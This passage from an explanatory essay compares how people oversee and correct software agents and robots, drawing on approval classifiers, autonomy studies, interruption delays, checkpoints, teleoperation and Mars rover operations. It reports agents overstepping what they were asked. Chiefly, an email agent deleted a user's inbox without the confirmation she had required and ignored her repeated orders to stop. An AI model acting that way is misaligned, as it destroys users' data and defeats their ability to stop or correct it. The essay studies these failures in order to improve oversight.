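| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Spelling out the combined effect may have helped, but the difference from the full log could be due to chance. It didn't help when the violation depended on how several steps were linked. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either prompt. The participants were probably more alert than most users. They refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest prompt, perhaps because half the requests they saw were unsafe. At 33 seconds each, 100 approvals would take 55 minutes, and few people would keep that up for an agent that is nearly always right.

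Anthropic's auto mode has another model do the approving. This classifier looks at the user's messages and the agent's commands, and blocks commands that seem destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans in August 2026. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment, but in an earlier test it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic says that it doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

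The classifier has no more information than the agent about what the user wants, but it can sometimes detect that the agent has guessed. In one example, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. The classifier is meant to block this because the user never named that job. Claude may then ask which job the user meant, and the answer is new evidence about the goal. But a query that groups sales by calendar quarter is approved because it destroys nothing, even if the worker wanted a different grouping. Automatic approval can therefore protect the company's database and still let the worker receive the wrong report.

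*Let the Agent Do It?* describes the same gap from the user's perspective, with agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* tracked how people supervised Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. A turn runs from a user's prompt until Claude stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January, one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes, though this threshold fell somewhat after the middle of the month.

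People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. The data also fit other explanations, such as experienced users attempting harder tasks, which the study acknowledges. Users interrupt only when they notice something, so these figures don't measure how many errors they missed.

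Anthropic's later study found an average of about 10 actions per prompt. At that rate, an interruption in 9% of turns is about one for every 110 actions. In these sessions, users probably make most of their corrections between turns, when Claude has stopped and they can look at the result.

Claude also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on these tasks as on the simplest ones. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. When people interrupted, they did so to supply missing technical context or a correction 32% of the time, and to change the requirements 5% of the time. Claude made all these classifications itself. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask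 unnecessary questions.

A typical turn is an awkward length for supervision. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* points out that most oversight tools assume a user with the time and motivation for a deliberate inspection. A user waiting 45 seconds for an agent has neither, and doesn't know in advance how long the wait will be.

Later figures show people giving agents more autonomy, within limits. By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Yet in a survey of 2,063 developers by the research firm SlashData, reported by ITmedia in October, only 7% said nothing limited the autonomy they gave agents. A third said unpredictable costs were a limit, so people may keep a run short because of the bill rather than doubts about the agent's judgement.

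### New instructions during a run

Many agents now accept messages while they work, so a user who spots a problem can send a correction without waiting for the next review. But the agent can't take the message into account until it chooses its next action, and then only if the surrounding software has already added the message to its context.

A typical Claude Code turn has 10 actions in 45 seconds, so a message would wait four or five seconds. If one action is a program that runs for ten minutes, the message may wait ten minutes. If the software holds messages until the turn ends, a correction sent early in one of the longest turns would wait about 45 minutes, and the agent would have finished the work by then.

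Agents that run indefinitely can add another delay. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that sleep between short runs. New events go into an inbox, and a separate program picks them up and starts the agent. This keeps events from getting lost or starting two competing runs. But a correction sent to the inbox during a run may have to wait there unless the designer gives it a faster route.

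Users should be able to stop an agent immediately without relying on it to read anything. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists the ability to interrupt, pause or take over as a separate safeguard from approving plans and steps. An incident in February 2026 shows why. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, posted on X that OpenClaw, an agent that handles email and calendars, had started quickly deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes the post: "I couldn't stop it from my phone." Yue had to run to the computer the agent was working on. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, her screenshots show the agent ignoring several orders to stop.

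The account comes from Yue, who called it a "rookie mistake". Reports differ on whether the agent deleted the whole inbox or a large part of it. The cause is less certain. The agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, and Yue suspects that the real one was large enough to trigger compaction, in which software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. Compaction could have removed the instruction to confirm. But Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also quotes Yue as saying that she had deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, and might have missed one.

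If compaction was the cause, the approval step failed because it existed only as a sentence in the agent's context. A permission prompt that the surrounding software enforces doesn't depend on that context. The test inbox was also a poor guide to neglect tolerance, because the agent never worked there long enough to fill its context. Yue noticed the error quickly and knew what she wanted, but she had no way to stop the agent from where she was.

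### What a saved state cannot restore

After a user has stopped an agent and explained what went wrong, a checkpoint can save some of the repair work. The later the error began, the more it saves. If the agent miscounts a region at action 25 of the quarterly report, the worker can restore the state after action 24 and keep nearly everything. If it misreads "quarterly" at action 3, the worker can keep only the first two actions.

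Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that returning the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These numbers are rough because they again come from Claude's judgements, not from reruns.

A checkpoint also covers only what the software saved. An email the agent has sent stays in the recipient's inbox, and a colleague may already have acted on it. Data the agent deleted from an outside service is gone unless the service kept a copy. In the run where an agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", restoring the agent's memory would have left the account with the wrong name.

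Restoring a checkpoint can even do new damage. An agent that returns to a point before it made a payment may have no record of the payment and make it again. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request an identifier, so the bank can recognise a repeat. But a language model rewrites the request each time, and Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that the second version may differ enough that the identifier no longer matches.

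One remedy is to record every outside action and its result separately from the agent's memory. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, explains how to build agents this way. If the program crashes during a long task, it runs again, rebuilds its state from the record, and skips most of the steps it had already completed. This does not correct goal errors, a distinction Prakash makes in the heading "Durable is not the same as correct". If the agent misread the request, the record preserves the misreading.

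Pausing for approval can cause problems because conditions may change while a person decides. Prakash's example is an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and tracks it for three weeks until the goods arrive. By the time the manager answers, the supplier may have raised the price or run out of stock, so the agent has to check the quote again before ordering and ask for approval again if the change matters.

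Permissions that users grant in advance have the same problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission may not fit the situation where the agent later uses it.

Delaying an irreversible action is usually easier than making up for it afterwards. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and recycle bins wherever the task allows. If the office agent saves its report as a draft, the worker can still notice that the first quarter begins in January. Once the agent has emailed the report to the board, the worker has to write to every recipient and explain that sales fell.

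## Is the real difference between robots and software, or between kinds of feedback?

If robots were easy to correct simply because they are robots, they would stay easy to correct when their operators couldn't respond immediately. Engineers have been testing this since the 1960s, when they began planning to operate machines on the Moon from Earth.

### Robots whose operators have to wait

Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, studied people using a remote arm that copied their hand movements after a delay. Most of them spontaneously began to move a little, stop, and wait to see the result before moving again. This "move and wait" strategy limits the damage from any one mistake, because an operator who moves the arm 5 centimetres at a time can go at most 5 centimetres wrong before seeing the result.

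Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with a more capable arm and a 3.5-second delay, created by running one video tape through two recorders. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg. Their time rose linearly with the number of waits. Final positioning also took a larger share of the time, presumably because people stopped to look more often when the work was delicate. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study related to remote surgery, people adopted the strategy of waiting between moves so readily that the researchers set a pace and a time limit to prevent it.

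These operators decided how far the arm would move before they looked again, whereas in unattended delegation the agent mostly decides how much it does between checks. But the arm in these experiments only copied the operator's hand and never had to guess what the operator wanted, so the results concern execution errors, not goal errors.

Move and wait is too slow for long distances. If a job takes 10 seconds and the operator stops to look six times, a 3.5-second delay stretches it to about 31 seconds. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* gives the round trip for a signal to Mars as about 25 minutes, so six stops would add two and a half hours.

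Ferrell and Sheridan (IEEE Spectrum, 1967) proposed supervisory control, in which a computer at the remote site makes limited decisions and a person oversees it. They wrote that direct control works badly when the operator has a disability or is busy with other tasks, when the signal is poor, or when the delay is long. The first situation covers both a disabled person using an assistive arm and a busy office worker who wants a quarterly report.

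In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan later described an exchange in which the person sends goals, constraints, plans and assumptions, and the machine returns its progress, its difficulties and, on request, raw sensor data. People work with coding agents in much the same way. Sheridan added that supervisory control helps even without a delay, because a machine on site can react to a collision or a slipping object faster than a distant person can. Hill and Bliss likewise found an advantage both with a three-second delay and without one.

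Such local reactions correct execution errors, but a gripper that tightens on a slipping cup will do so whether or not the operator wanted that cup. Sheridan suggested that operators catch mistaken commands by trying them on a simulator before sending them. He also warned that control becomes unstable if the remote arm's contact forces push back continuously on the operator's hand after a delay.

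### Commands for a day on Mars

*First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot with very slow feedback. Engineers can usually send the Perseverance rover at most one batch of commands per sol, or Martian day. In its first 210 sols, the rover carried out 20,764 arm and sampling commands, or about 99 per sol. That number of actions per batch is near the top of the range for the delegated software tasks in Gulati and colleagues' timing experiment.

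The comparison is misleading, though, because people planned the rover's commands in detail. A batch can run to thousands of lines, so it contains far more decisions than one request for a report and leaves much less unspecified.

The rover has more freedom when driving, since engineers usually give it a waypoint and its software picks the path. It compares images about every metre to measure how much its wheels are slipping, and checks the result against a limit. Engineers also mark zones it must not enter, to protect it from hazards its software can't detect.

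None of these safeguards would reveal that the rover had driven to a rock the scientists didn't want. The team would learn that from the data the rover sent back and change the plan for a later sol, so correcting a goal error takes at least a sol. Staffing makes this easier, because the person who writes the commands for a sampling job typically also assesses the result the next day and helps plan the recovery if something went wrong.

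On sols 1707 and 1709, Perseverance also followed waypoints that a language model, Anthropic's Claude, had chosen from orbital images and slope data. It drove 456 metres in total, according to Universe Today. R&D World reports that engineers first ran the commands through a simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables. Human drivers made small changes to avoid sand ripples, which UDLAP, a Mexican university, says were visible in ground-level images that Claude had not seen.

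Reviewing a plan worked much better for the rover than in the experiment by He and colleagues, where people rarely recognised flawed plans for everyday tasks. The rover's reviewers were experts, had a simulator, and had evidence that the planner lacked. But they were mostly checking whether the route was safe, and people had already decided where the rover should go.

### Taking over or sharing control

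A robot can also ignore a user who is right beside it. Jiang, Warnell and Stone (2021), in *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle*, distinguish two common ways of dividing control. In task-level control, the robot takes over for a whole task, such as getting through a doorway, and ignores the user's steering until it finishes. In servo-level control, it continuously combines the user's motor commands with its own, as blending does.

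Task-level takeover is a short version of unattended delegation, even if the user stays in the room. The gift-wrapping robot that committed to a guess behaved much like this. Jiang and colleagues also classify the method of Javdani and colleagues as task-level takeover, which seems wrong because the fork system responds to the joystick throughout.

Their own method lets the user steer a goal instead of the motors. The joystick swings a target point that stays 2 metres from the wheelchair. The software shifts this point away from obstacles, and a planner drives the chair towards it. Twenty students drove a simulated wheelchair through doorways along a marked path that the software didn't know about, and the researchers measured how far the chair strayed from the path. The chair responded to users significantly better with this method than with blending, and users were more satisfied.

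Jiang and colleagues say that the method is also more responsive than task-level control, but they left task-level control out of the experiment. By their definition, task-level control ignores the user during a takeover, so it must be less responsive then. How much that matters depends on how long the takeovers last and how often people want to change course.

Messaging a software agent while it works is similar to steering the wheelchair's target point, because both change the goal and leave the individual steps to the machine. An agent that reads new messages after every action is therefore more like this wheelchair than like a robot that takes over a whole task.

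### Speech for the task and a joystick for the movement

*Assistron* splits the user's input between instructions and a joystick. The user says what to do, and a pretrained vision-language-action model starts doing it. When the gripper is about to close or open on something, the system hands that step to the user, who can also take the joystick at any other time.

The joystick changes the robot's next movement by Bayes' rule,

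*P*(*a* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*u* | *a*) × *P*(*a*).

Here *a* is a short stretch of movement, *u* is the joystick command, and *P*(*a*) is how likely the model was to make that movement without the command. The fork system applied the same rule to goals, so each push had a lasting effect on its goal estimate. In *Assistron*, a push affects only the movement under way. When the user lets go, the model continues with the last spoken instruction from the arm's current position.

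Seventeen people without robotics experience used the system to open a drawer and put four objects in their places, following a picture that the robot couldn't see. With speech alone, the robot completed an average of 13.7% of the five subtasks and always reached the seven-minute limit. Adding the joystick raised the average to 91%.

The people using speech alone had a fast correction loop, since they could give new instructions during the run, but they had no way to correct the movements that were failing. The model often interpreted the task correctly but couldn't grasp or release objects precisely, and another spoken instruction doesn't help much when the gripper is 2 centimetres too far left.

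The reverse also happens. The paper acknowledges that the joystick can't reliably fix severe misunderstandings, such as a wrong interpretation of the instruction, though it can sometimes help a little. In one run, a user asked the arm to put a grape in the drawer, but it stayed at the drawer handle until the user pulled it back with the joystick. It then went for the grape.

People also spent 41.7% of the time making corrections with the joystick and another 14.8% speaking. The paper says *Assistron* halves the time spent in active control, but the reported time fell by 40%, from 306 seconds with the plain joystick to about 183. People found *Assistron* easier to use than the plain joystick but trusted it less.

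### A language assistant that keeps a list of goals

Software can also keep an explicit estimate of the user's goal and revise it with each input. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) builds on assistance games, mathematical models of a person and a machine working towards a goal that only the person knows. The goal is usually fixed and comes from a known set. In the paper's "open-universe" version, the person has a set of goals that can grow, shrink or change during the conversation, and the reward is the number of current goals the agent satisfies.

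For example, a user might first ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12 people, and then say it can't contain dairy. Exact calculation is impossible when a goal can be any sentence, so the researchers use a method called GOOD. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals and drops any sets that no longer fit. In one version, it then compares the remaining sets in pairs and judges which of each pair is more likely given the conversation.

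A set gets two win points when the model judges it the likelier of a pair, and two loss points when it is the less likely. If both seem equally likely, each gets one win point, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets one loss point. With *α* win points and *β* loss points, a set's score is

*α* / (*α* + *β*).

A set that wins three comparisons, is rated equally likely in one and loses one has seven win points and two loss points, for a score of 0.78. The agent acts on sets whose scores are high and certain enough, and can ask about the others.

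Unlike the probabilities in the fork system, these scores don't have to sum to one. If every set on the list seems unlikely, they can all score badly, which could indicate to the agent that the real goal is missing. The robot with only the notepad and the tape on its list had no such signal when its user wanted the drawer.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, the pairwise method found it every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely candidate worked 59% to 63% of the time. When a model had to write the candidates itself, the pairwise method was right 33% of the time, about the same as a model that answered the question directly. Ranking goals was therefore much easier than thinking of the right one. The questions came from a public dataset rather than from people delegating work, so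 the percentages may not carry over to real requests.

The main experiments used simulated users and covered shopping, coding and household robot tasks. In each area, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat agents that had only the conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost. This result is fairly weak because comparing the best of several versions with a single rival favors GOOD. A language model also did most of the scoring, though its ratings agreed closely with people's on a small sample.

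The gains were larger in the coding and robot tasks than in the shopping task. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because many different shopping carts would satisfy the same user, whereas the other two tasks demand more specific results. If so, how specific the result must be matters more here than whether the assistant has a body. But the robot was simulated and received its input as text, so the experiment left out most of what makes robots different from software.

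### Is the contrast overstated?

Software can get fast feedback too. GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types, and the programmer can reject a wrong guess by typing something else. *AssistanceZero* criticises Copilot for being unable to ask when a task is ambiguous, but that matters less when a wrong guess takes only a glance to check. Robots and software therefore both appear in each column of this table.

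| | The user can correct it within seconds | The user can correct it only after a long gap |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | The fork system, the wheelchair | Perseverance, a robot that takes over a long task |
| Software | Code completion, a short exchange with an assistant | The unattended quarterly report |

The fork and the quarterly report are in opposite corners of the table. Comparing them also ignores how much a person can convey in words. A user can settle the question by saying "I meant fiscal quarters," which no joystick movement could express. If the agent has only written a draft, it can replace the draft's wrong table in a few actions.

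The number of possible goals alone is less of an obstacle than it seems, which weakens the reply that software agents face far more of them. Suppose a robot starts with 1,000 equally likely goals, and each push is 1.5 times as likely under the true goal as under any other. After 18 pushes, the true goal is more likely than all the others combined. With a million goals, this takes 35 pushes. At two pushes a second, the robot needs 9 seconds for 1,000 goals and about 18 seconds for a million.

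Inferring a user's goal is hard mainly because many goals call for the same early actions, so the input can't distinguish them, and because other goals are missing from the system's list of possible goals. Robots have this problem too. Newman (2024) describes setting a table or loading a dishwasher as tasks with almost endless possible preferences.

Another reply is that a user's silence is evidence only if the user might be watching. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure of its guess, and a watching user would object to a wrong guess 80% of the time and to a right one 5% of the time. If a watching user says nothing, the guess becomes 95% likely to be right. If the chance that the user is watching is only 10%, silence raises the estimate to just 81%. If the user has certainly left, the estimate stays at 80%, however many actions the assistant takes.

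This is a good reason not to treat an unattended run as approved work. But the argument is about attention, so it applies equally to a rover whose operators haven't yet received its pictures. The fork system doesn't use silence as evidence even though its user is watching, and its advantage is that the user can object in time.

### With equal delay and equal input

If you ask a household robot to set the table for guests and then leave it alone for 30 actions, it might lay six places with the everyday plates when you wanted the good ones. Every plate is in the right position, so nothing the robot can check will reveal the mistake. This case has the same number of actions per input as the quarterly report example, and the same wait for a correction.

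Having a body would make the robot's mistake harder to repair. The robot has to carry the everyday plates back before it can lay the others, whereas the software agent can delete its table at once. If both receive the same feedback, the software agent's mistake may even be easier to correct, as long as the agent hasn't sent the report to anyone.

A robot's guess about what the user wants is probably still easier to see than a software agent's. Anyone watching can see an arm move towards the wrong bite, but only someone who reads a database query can see that it wrongly groups sales by calendar quarter. A person who is present and able to stop the software agent instantly could still miss the error. A robot's guess is harder to see when several goals require the same movement. Software could make its guesses easier to see by displaying its assumptions, although the display that Grunde-McLaughlin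 and colleagues tested hardly improved accuracy.

Robots also need much of their input to carry out a task rather than to learn what the user wants. *Assistron* users spent nearly three times as long on the joystick as on speech, mostly to help an arm that already had its task. A software agent usually gets an error message when a command fails, so it needs less help of this kind. Two systems could therefore take the same number of actions per input while one received much less evidence about what the user wanted.

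Feedback seems to explain more of the contrast than embodiment does, but nobody appears to have tested this directly by giving a physical robot and a software agent equally ambiguous goals, the same delay and the same number of actions per input. Black and the gift-wrapping study varied feedback only for robots, and Gulati and colleagues varied it only for software. Ma and colleagues used one method for both robot and software tasks but didn't match the tasks for difficulty or ambiguity.
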